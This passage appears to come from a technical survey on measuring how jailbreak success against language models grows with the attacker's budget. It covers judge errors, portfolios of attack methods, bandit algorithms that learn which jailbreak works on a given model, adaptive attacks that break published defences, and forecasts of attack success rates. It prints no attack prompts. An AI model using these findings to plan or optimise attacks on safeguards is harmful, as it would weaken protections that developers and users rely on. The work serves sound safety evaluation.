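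Testing more targets could settle the question. If there is a true minimum, the turn will stay near 1/p_min however many similar targets researchers add. If difficulty is lognormal, larger sets will contain harder targets and the turn will come after more attempts. With the values fitted to the larger Qwen model, the typical hardest target takes about 4,900 attempts on average in a set of 100, about 11,000 in a set of 400 and about 57,000 in a set of 10,000. Researchers would need to make this comparison with the adversarial text that produced the exponential curves.

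### Finite and infinite average costs

For the larger Qwen model under Granite's labels, Biroli estimates a mean barrier μ of 4.40 and a spread σ of 1.76. A target of median difficulty therefore has a p of e^(−4.40), or about 1.2%, and takes about 80 attempts on average. The mean over all targets is

e^(μ + σ²/2) ≈ 380 attempts.

The mean is far above the median because a few targets are very hard. The hardest 4% of targets, which each take more than 1,800 attempts on average, account for half of the mean. The mean is still finite, whereas a Beta law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite mean.

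The next table compares this lognormal with a power law that matches its unbroken share and its local exponent, 0.49, at 100 attempts. In the averages, each unbroken target again counts as using the whole budget.

| Budget per target | Unbroken, lognormal | Unbroken, power law | Average attempts, lognormal | Average attempts, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 54 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 12% | 186 | 215 |
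| 10,000 | 0.43% | 3.9% | 329 | 740 |
| 100,000 | 0.007% | 1.2% | 378 | 2,400 |

The power law and lognormal curves are similar up to 1,000 attempts. At 10,000, the power law predicts nine times as many unbroken targets as the lognormal, and its average number of attempts is more than twice as high and still growing. If the lognormal is correct, a developer who assumes a power law will overestimate how many targets withstand a patient attacker.

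The data do not show that the mean is finite. A finite mean requires the local exponent to eventually stay above 1, but on this model it had reached only 0.89 at 3,000 attempts under Granite and 0.65 under HarmBench. The conclusion that the mean is finite depends on the lognormal continuing to hold for targets harder than these.

### How judge errors bend the curve

A judge's false positives accumulate with the number of attempts. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per attempt, independent errors would make 63% of unbreakable targets appear broken after 1,000 attempts.

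When some successes are real, a false-positive rate of ε multiplies the unbroken share after N attempts by (1 − ε)^N. In the mixed Beta population from the previous section, the true success rate was 89% after 1,000 attempts. With an ε of 0.1%, the measured rate would be 96%. After 10,000 attempts, the true rate would be 96% and the measured rate almost exactly 100%. The measured unbroken share is a power law multiplied by an exponential, the same form as Halder's equation. Uniform judge errors can therefore look exactly like a minimum p, and adding more targets would not reveal the difference.

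If the judge instead overlooks half of all harmful answers, p is halved on every target and the attack appears to need about twice as many attempts. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape.

A judge's false positives do little harm when the number of attempts is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits an answer the judge has accepted. The system's true success rate is at most Nε lower than it would be with a judge that never accepts wrong answers, where N is the number of attempts and ε is the average false-positive rate. At ε = 0.1%, this bound is one percentage point for 10 attempts, but 100 points for 1,000 attempts, where it no longer guarantees anything. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raises the same problem for programs that keep generating solutions until one passes an imperfect test.

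Successes that take the most attempts determine the tail, and they are also the most likely to be false positives. With a false-positive rate of ε = 0.1%, fewer than 1% of flagged responses are false on a target where each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1. That share rises to about 50% at p = 0.001 and 91% at p = 0.0001. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical problem solving, where human experts rejected a larger share of accepted answers on problems that had needed more attempts.

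Biroli checked both judges with a blind human audit of 500 responses from the smaller Qwen model. Humans upheld 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. But of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%. Humans also found harmful content in three of 96 responses that both judges had passed. The judges passed about 3.8 million responses in all, so they probably missed more harmful answers than they caught.

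Granite's errors were concentrated on the hardest requests. For the 20 hardest, humans checked 97 responses that Granite had flagged and HarmBench had not, and they agreed with Granite on only two. Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to these requests. The curve's turn to an exponential at about 111 attempts on this model therefore reflects how often Granite made mistakes on the hardest requests, rather than how often the model answered them.

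The choice of judge also changes the estimated number of attempts an attack takes. On the larger Qwen model, counting only responses that both judges flag raises μ to 6.74 and σ to 2.25. The median target then takes about 850 attempts and the mean is about 10,600, which is 28 times the mean under Granite alone.

Other audits have found similar problems. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an automated judge flagged 6,642 responses in attacks on four open models, and human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per target instead of stopping at the first. Using a panel of judges does not solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong.

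Checking flagged responses by hand can flatten the curve artificially if the attack has already stopped. Hughes and colleagues rejected some apparent successes after their attack had stopped trying those targets, so the targets counted as unbroken without receiving the rest of their 10,000 attempts. They say this produced misleading plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. To avoid this, they would have had to resume the attack after each rejected success.

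Judge errors could even account for much of the rise in the exponent on the larger Qwen model. A uniform false-positive rate of ε adds N × ε to the local exponent at N attempts. Biroli estimates an ε of about one in 10,000 for Granite on this model, and including it barely changed the fitted mean and spread. But it would add 0.1 to the exponent at 1,000 attempts and 0.3 at 3,000. Subtracting N × ε from the Granite column changes 0.33, 0.49, 0.63, 0.74 and 0.89 to 0.33, 0.48, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.59. The corrected exponent levels off, as it would for a power law. The correction is rough, because the errors are probably not uniform and the estimate of ε assumes the barrier model.

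## Attackers who combine several methods

Each cost curve in the previous sections describes one attack method. A real attacker can try several, and a target that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Researchers who study solvers use the term "portfolio" for a set of methods that share one budget.

### The analogy with investment

Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, took the idea from finance. They judged a set of search programs by the average and spread of its running time, much as an investor judges a set of assets by its expected return and risk.

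The methods in a portfolio can run in parallel or take turns on one machine, and the search ends when any of them succeeds. A parallel search therefore takes only as long as its fastest method, whereas the return on an investment portfolio is a weighted average of the returns on its assets. A method with erratic running times can be valuable because one lucky run ends the search.

Gomes and Selman (1997), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, compared two randomised heuristics for filling an empty 20-by-20 Latin square. The quick heuristic was more likely to finish within about five backtracks, and the steadier one did better on longer runs. With two processors, it was best to run the steadier heuristic on both. With five, giving two processors to the quick heuristic lowered the expected time but slightly raised the standard deviation. With 20, the best portfolio used only the quick heuristic,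 since at least one of the 20 copies would probably finish early.

Mixing methods did not help when one heuristic was ahead at every point. Gomes and Selman's later *Algorithm portfolios* (2001) reports a similar result for a delivery planning problem. With two processors, a cautious search did far better than an erratic one, but with 20 the best portfolio was 20 copies of the erratic search.

### The survival function of a portfolio

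Suppose k methods share a budget of n attempts on one target, and method i receives a share wᵢ of the budget. Let Sᵢ(m) be the probability that method i has not succeeded after m attempts. The portfolio is still unsuccessful only if every method is. If the methods succeed or fail independently on this target, the probabilities multiply:

S(n) = S₁(w₁n) × S₂(w₂n) × … × Sₖ(wₖn).

If each method has a small, constant success probability pᵢ per attempt, then Sᵢ(m) is about e^(−pᵢm), and the product is about e^(−(w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ)n). The portfolio then behaves like a single method whose success probability is the weighted average of its members' probabilities. It cannot beat the best method for that target, but the attacker may not know which method that is. With equal shares, the portfolio needs on average at most about k times as many attempts as the best method. *How Sequential Algorithm Portfolios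 can benefit Black Box Optimization* (2026) studies the same situation in numerical optimisation, where dividing a budget among solvers can help if the best one isn't known in advance.

The gain can be much larger if single runs are heavy-tailed. When two power-law survival functions multiply, their exponents add. Two methods with b = 0.6 on a target each have an infinite mean, but together they have an exponent of 1.2 and a finite mean. Restarts can also remove this kind of tail, but they require a cutoff.

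### A weak method that earns its place

Portfolios are most useful when different methods work on different targets. Suppose an attacker has three methods and 100 targets, with these success probabilities per attempt:

| Targets | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker can make 200 attempts on each target.

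| Attempts on each target | Targets broken |
|---|---|
| 200 with A | 74 |
| 200 with B | 74 |
| 200 with C | 20 |
| 100 with A, 100 with B | 74 |
| 100 with A, 100 with C | 89 |

Method C has by far the lowest success rate, but adding it to A helps much more than adding B does. Method B adds nothing because it works on the same targets as A, while C breaks targets that A almost never breaks.

When an attacker has few attempts, using some of them on C breaks fewer targets. With ten attempts per target, A alone breaks about 28 targets, while five attempts each with A and C break about 20.

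The same is true of solvers. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues, in *A Portfolio Approach to Algorithm Selection*, observe that a problem rarely has one best algorithm, because different algorithms do well on different instances. Algorithms that are slow on average can form a fast portfolio if they are slow on different inputs.

### When methods fail on the same targets

The product rule applies to one target at a time. Applying it to success rates for a whole benchmark can give badly wrong answers.

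Suppose the attacker in the example makes 200 attempts with each of two methods. A and B each leave about 26% of targets unbroken, so the product rule predicts that together they will leave 7% unbroken and break 93%. They actually break 77%. For A and C, the rule predicts that they will break 79%, but they actually break 90%.

The error comes from averaging. Let S_A and S_B be the probabilities that a given target survives each method. Across all targets,

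average of (S_A × S_B) = (average of S_A) × (average of S_B) + Cov(S_A, S_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same targets and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. Gomes and Selman mention covariance as another criterion for choosing a portfolio.

Overlap also determines whether a portfolio shortens the tail over a benchmark. In the Beta population with α = 0.4 from the section on differences between targets, about 4.2% of targets remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts. Suppose the attacker then makes 10,000 attempts with a second method that has the same distribution of p. If a target's difficulty for one method is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, only 0.18% remain unbroken, and the exponent doubles to 0.8. A third such method would raise it to 1.2 and make the mean finite. But if each target has the same p for both methods,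 using the second method is equivalent to making 10,000 more attempts with the first. About 3.2% of targets then remain unbroken, and the exponent is still 0.4.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure overlap, researchers need to know which targets each method broke. Success rates alone show only that the share broken by at least one method lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates. In Franco's tests on Opus 4.8, for example, TAP broke 8.5% of requests and PAP broke 3.0%, so together they broke between 8.5% and 11.5%.

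Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured the overlap between three versions of PAIR, the attack that rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Each version gave the attacker model different instructions. They tested all three on the same 100 harmful requests with two small open models. The table compares the measured share of requests broken by at least one version with the share the product rule predicts from the separate success rates.

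| Model and rounds of rewriting | Separate rates | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 1 round | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, 2 rounds | 42%, 31%, 47% | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B, 3 rounds | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1 round | 28%, 31%, 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 2 rounds | 53%, 56%, 61% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 3 rounds | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96% | 93% |

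The rule is nearly right after one round. After three rounds, about twice as many requests remain unbroken as the rule predicts, although the difference is only a few requests per model. We would expect this if some requests are hard for all three versions.

Maple and colleagues emphasise that the three versions together broke 88% of requests on Mistral, against 69% for the best one alone. But running all three for three rounds each takes nine rounds instead of three, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. With only three rounds in total, the attacker did better by staying with the best version (69%) than by trying each version once (48%). The best version's chance of success rose from 24% in the first round to about 42% in the third, and an attacker who switched early missed that increase.

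*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests defences for models that read both images and text against 11 attacks. One of its measures is the share of targets that only a given attack breaks, which is how much the combined success rate would fall without that attack. With a guard model in place, four to six of the attacks broke targets that no other attack did, and the best single attack broke only 53% to 73% of the targets that at least one of the 11 broke.

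This measure can undervalue attacks that duplicate each other. If two attacks break the same 50 targets, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may leave all 50 unbroken.

The average success rate per attack was even more misleading. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the combined rate was 3.3 times the average for the undefended model and 6.8 times the average for one of the defended models. A defence that blocks most attacks can sharply lower the average while the few remaining attacks still break many targets.

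### Learning which method to use

An attacker who knows many methods can learn by trial which ones work on a particular model. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. One solution, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each method. Before each attempt, it draws a random value from each range and picks the method with the highest draw. The result narrows that method's range. Methods with few trials have wide ranges, so the algorithm still tries them occasionally.

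*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used several bandit algorithms to choose among 70 known attack methods against 15 open models. The algorithms trained on 9,036 harmful requests, mostly trying one method on each, and then attacked 1,239 new ones. Testing every method on every training request would have taken about 630,000 queries per model.

When the attacker tried one method on each new request, choosing it by Thompson sampling gave an average success rate 37 percentage points higher than choosing at random. On one OpenAI open model, Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of requests, while a method that was among the best on most models succeeded on 6%. When the attacker could try five different methods on each request, the best average success rate was 97%.

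These rates partly reflect how easy the requests were, since the models answered 44% of them without any attack method. Thompson sampling's gain over the best single method comes from finding a different method for each model. On any one model, its expected success rate with one try per request can't exceed the best method's rate. It doesn't use a request's wording to choose a method, so its expected rate is a weighted average of the rates of the 70 methods.

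The attacker might do nearly as well by simply testing each method on 129 requests, for about the same total cost, and keeping the best. Shukla and colleagues show that this can do badly, but only when the requests come in an order they chose to make it fail. If the order were random, the attacker could estimate each method's success rate with a standard error of about four percentage points or less, and so would usually choose a method close to the best.

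There is much less evidence for commercial systems. In a small test on xAI's Grok, an algorithm trained against an open Llama model succeeded on 21% of requests, and the rate varied considerably with the settings and the time of day.

### Stronger attackers and older measurements

Attackers can also design a new method for a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested 12 published defences with gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best and adapted it. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that add or mark text in the prompt, attack success rates were as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks and above 95% with adaptive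 search. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human testers collectively succeeded every time. The human result pools successes from a competition with over 500 participants, so it is weak evidence of what one person could do. The study was designed to test whether attackers could break the defences at all, not to measure how much effort they needed.

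An existing method can become more effective because the model running it improves. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models on 50 harmful requests. They removed the attackers' safety training and used two attacks, PAIR and Crescendo. Crescendo leads up to a request over several turns. They scored each pair by the higher of the two attacks' success rates within 25 attempts.

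The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converted each score x to logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Their median formula for the success rate was

logit(ASR) = 1.5 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.7.

For a target that scores 40% on the exam, the formula gives a success rate of 10% for an attacker that scores 20%, 33% for one that scores 40% and 63% for one that scores 60%. A better attack method raises the success rate at every attacker score.

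Exam scores are only a rough guide to robustness. Some early Llama models resisted far stronger attackers, apparently because of heavy safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left those models out of the median formula. More capable targets may also have had better safety training, which would make the effect of capability look larger than it is. The best attacker scored only about 62%, so applying the formula to today's attackers means extrapolating.

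The formula implies that newer targets should be harder for a fixed attacker to break. But a model already in use does not become more capable, while attackers can switch to each new open model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems when a much stronger open model appears.

A measured cost curve can go out of date even if the target stays the same. Attackers keep their old methods when they gain new ones, so unless the developer adds safeguards, the share of targets an attacker can break within a given budget should only grow. If a better attacker raises p tenfold on every hard target and the tail exponent is 0.4, the unbroken share at a large budget falls by a factor of about 2.5, but the exponent stays the same. A new method that works where the old ones failed could instead make the tail much lighter.

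## Predicting success at large budgets from small tests

A developer might make 100 attempts on each target, while a determined attacker can make 100,000. Testing at the attacker's scale is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from a smaller test. They make n attempts on each of K targets, estimate how the per-attempt success probability p varies across targets, and use that distribution to calculate ASR@N for an N far above n. They keep attacking each target after the first success, because the time of the first success alone gives a poor estimate of p.

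### Fitting the distribution of difficulty

Feng and colleagues call their version of this procedure SABER. It assumes that attempts on a target are independent and that p follows a Beta distribution across targets. It has four steps:

1. Make n attempts on each target and count the successes, k.
2. Write down the probability of each count for given values of α and β. Averaged over all possible values of p, it is P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β)/B(α, β). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution.
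3. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, by maximising the product of P(k) over all targets.
4. Use the power law that the Beta distribution implies to predict ASR@N.

The beta-binomial formula allows for the difference between a target's observed success rate, k/n, and its true rate, p. A target with p = 0.005, for example, has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts, which would make its observed rate zero. A cruder method that fits the Beta distribution directly to the observed rates would treat that zero as the true rate.

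In the last step, the unbroken share at a large budget N is about A × N^(−α), where A is a constant that depends on α and β. Feng and colleagues usually avoid calculating A by using the success rate they measured at n attempts. The unbroken share there is about A × n^(−α), so dividing one expression by the other removes A:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

In one test, random changes to the characters in a request broke about 77.2% of targets on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini within 100 attempts. With the paper's fitted α of 0.37 for this attack, the formula predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.228 × 0.1^0.37, or 90.3%, at 1,000 attempts. The measured rate was 92.6%. SABER's own prediction, averaged over five random samples of 100 attempts per target, was 89.4%.

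SABER's average error at 1,000 attempts is 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The baseline treats each target's observed rate k/n as its true p and averages 1 − (1 − k/n)^N over the targets.

This baseline is easy to beat. It predicts at least a 99.996% chance of success within 1,000 attempts for any target with even one success in 100, and no chance for a target with none. It therefore predicts that an attacker with ten times the budget will break no additional targets. Its error is essentially the rise in the success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts, most of which SABER predicted.

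The same experiments show why a ranking of attacks at one budget can be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, with one attempt per target, ADV-LLM, which uses a specially trained language model to write additions to a request, did better than random character changes. By 15 attempts, the character changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had broken 92.6% of targets, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM has an average p of about 27% but an α of only 0.16, so it breaks many targets easily and barely affects many others. The character changes have an average p of about 15% and an α of 0.37. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

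The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate τ:

N ≈ n × ((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α).

In three tests that started from 200 attempts per target, the predicted budgets for 95% success were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured budgets were 484, 320 and 223. These are good predictions, but none extrapolated beyond two and a half times the size of the test. When α is small, a slight error in it greatly changes the predicted budget. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, an α of 0.16 gives about 25 million attempts for 95% success, and 0.20 gives about 2 million.

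A test with a fixed total number of attempts usually estimates α more precisely if it spreads them across many targets. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total and a true α of 0.4, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimates from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 targets. But they assumed that the Beta distribution was correct, and ten attempts per target would reveal little about whether it was correct for the hardest targets.

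### Problems with fitting a straight line

Hughes and colleagues predicted success rates at large budgets by fitting a straight line, on log-log axes, to the success rates they calculated at many budgets up to n. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several flaws in this method. All the points on the line come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more precise than others. Some fitted lines also gave success rates above 100%.

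A slower tail can also be hard to detect at small budgets. Suppose the unbroken share is 0.9 × N^(−0.6) + 0.01 × N^(−0.1). At 100 attempts, the slowly falling second term makes up only 10% of the unbroken share, so the fitted line mostly reflects the first term. At 100,000 attempts, the second term makes up 78%.

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of p instead. A target with no successes in n attempts could have any p from zero to roughly 1/n, so they group all such targets together and choose a distribution that puts the right share of targets in that range. On simulated data with a true exponent of 0.15, the relative error in their estimated exponent was about a tenth of the error from the straight-line fit, and the straight-line fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to do as well. But all the simulated populations had an exact power law near p = 0. The test therefore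 shows that the method estimates the exponent efficiently when there is a power law, but it doesn't show whether the method can be used to check for one.

Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that this grouping gives too much weight to very hard targets and makes predictions at large budgets too low. They use the beta-binomial formula, as SABER does, and give each new attempt to the target with the fewest successes so far. Their predictions for harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming problems were closer to the measured rates than those of either earlier method. They had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check the distribution for p below about one in 10,000.

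### Attempts, attackers and targets that differ from the test

All these methods assume that attempts on a target are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that learn from earlier attempts, because p then changes during the search. Attempts can also be too similar. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 supposedly separate attempts in their own experiment were nearly copies of one, and they recommend checking how many responses are distinct. If the copies were exact, every target would have either no successes or 100, so the fitted α would be close to zero and the forecast would show almost no growth with more attempts.

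The forecast also applies only to the attack the researchers tested. On GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across three attacks and two judges. A tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by 1.4 at the low end and by almost 10 at the high end. A new attack's α could fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

The exponent also depends on the choice of targets. When Feng and colleagues fitted SABER to random subsets of 40 targets, its average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points. A fairly small sample can therefore represent the benchmark it came from, but this test does not show whether the benchmark represents what real attackers want.

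Any errors by the judge also carry over into the forecast. When Nguyen and colleagues informally reviewed their results by hand, they put the success rate at about 42%, below the stricter judge's 50%. They did not determine how much of the gain from repeated sampling came from incoherent answers that the judge accepted.

### Two fits that agree at 100 attempts

It is hardest to check whether the fitted shape still holds for values of p too small to measure. Consider two sets of targets:

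- The smooth set is the mixed population used earlier, in which p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4.
- In the split set, 10% of targets have p = 0. For the rest, p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.55 and β = 5.

Feng and colleagues suggest a distribution like that of the split set for cases where an attack can never break some of the targets.

Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts on each of 159 targets. On average, the smooth set gives 42.0 targets with no successes, 16.3 with one and 11.1 with two. The split set gives 42.1, 13.9 and 10.3. The number of targets with exactly one success typically varies by about four through chance, so this test cannot tell the two sets apart, even though their success rates at larger budgets are very different.

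| Attempts per target | ASR, smooth set | ASR, split set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 41.6% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 88.7% |
| 100,000 | 98.3% | 89.6% |

At 100,000 attempts, the split set has six times as many unbroken targets as the smooth set. A researcher who fitted an ordinary Beta distribution to the first 100 attempts would predict about 98% success for either set. Even 1,000 attempts per target might not be enough to tell the sets apart, because about 17 targets would remain unbroken in the smooth set and 23 in the split set, a difference that chance could produce.

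SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were mostly too low. A large group of unbreakable targets would have made them too high, so the attacks in those tests probably had few such targets. But those predictions extrapolated from 100 attempts by only a factor of ten, and predicting success at 100,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of 1,000. Biroli's comparison of the barrier model with the Beta law stopped at 10,000 attempts, and *Escaping Alignment* acknowledges that more accurate results at large budgets would need more than its 400 requests.

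### Measuring very small probabilities

Researchers would need less extrapolation if they could measure p directly on the hardest targets. About three of the 159 targets in the smooth set have p below one in 100,000, compared with about 17 in the split set, so measurements at this level would distinguish the two.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability of one in 100,000 by ordinary sampling may take about a million responses. Doing so for the 42 targets that survived the first 100 attempts would take about 42 million.

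Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Researchers weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in 1,000 under the altered one, it counts as 0.001 of a success. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful responses, provided the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

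Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five open models and 313 harmful requests. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The same study shows how much a test with one response per request can miss. In such a test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models, each answered 1.6% of requests harmfully. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Qwen looked less safe than Llama until about 1,000 responses per request.

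Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of an altered model that the method requires. Each event was the appearance of a particular piece of text, which is much easier to check for than harmfulness, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates were also rough, with 95% of repeated estimates on the smaller model falling within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the true value.

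Importance sampling can fail if the altered model produces only some of the kinds of harmful response that the original could produce. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because a single response carries an enormous weight.

Liu and colleagues generate many responses in parallel from the unaltered model and pause them at set points. At each pause, they copy the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however they choose which responses to copy, but poor choices make it less precise. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related splitting technique from physics.

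Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use them on commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works without this access and applies it to ten open models and two frontier models. The method estimates how often prompts from a chosen reference distribution make a model use extreme amounts of computation.

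A small probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can change the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst paraphrase. An estimate of p for best-of-N would therefore have to include the rare variations that work well.

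### Forecasting the worst query in deployment

A developer may also want to know how badly the model will respond to the worst of the many queries its users send. That depends on the queries most likely to cause harm, whereas ASR@N at large budgets depends on the targets least likely to do so.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. They measure this for a small set of queries and forecast the highest value in a much larger set. The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

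Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is nearly a straight line at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this fit, −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries.

Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^-6), and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (10^-4). The exponent shrinks in magnitude from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

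Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Low forecasts give false reassurance, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

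Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but ignores other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

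Angell and colleagues' estimates, which take less computation, could replace the single-sentence measure. They used these estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests, and the predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets, so this mainly tests new wordings. It also tests extrapolation only to a set about twice as large.

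Safety training does not necessarily make such forecasts more reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same, and a forecast may still underestimate the worst case. The paper proposes training the model to make the forecast more accurate, while allowing only changes that lower the risk scores.

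## Targets that no attack has broken yet

When a test stops after 1,000 attempts, the number of attempts needed to break each unbroken target is censored, meaning researchers know only that it is above 1,000. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis, the set of methods they use for it, also works for attacks.

### Two shortcuts that fail

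Leaving the unbroken targets out of the analysis makes a model look weaker than it is, because the targets that remain are the ones that broke quickly.

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) tested three small open models with 60 HarmBench requests, repeating each request word for word until the model gave a harmful answer or had resisted ten times.

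| Model | Requests broken | Reported median tries | Unbroken after 5 tries | Unbroken after 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 2 | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 52% | 2 | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7% | 6 | 97% | 93% |

The reported medians apparently cover only the broken requests. They make Llama and Phi-3 look equally weak, although Phi-3 failed on five times as many requests. The median over all requests is above ten tries for Llama and between six and ten for Phi-3. Topol also contrasts a median of 1 for Phi-3 on misinformation requests with 7 for Llama, but Llama's figure comes from a single broken request out of 20.

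The opposite shortcut is to count every unbroken target as robust, which makes a model look stronger than it is. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks with software tools. One model wrote plans that split a harmful task into steps, and another followed each plan in a conversation of up to ten turns. The attack tried up to ten plans on each of 176 requests.

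In English, the attack succeeded on 44% of requests to GPT-5.1. When the researchers also ran it in six other languages, it succeeded on 77% of requests in at least one of the seven. It therefore succeeded in another language on about 59% of the requests where it had failed in English. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts, since the researchers used English plans in every language.

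### The rule of three

Suppose 1,000 independent attempts on one target all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%.

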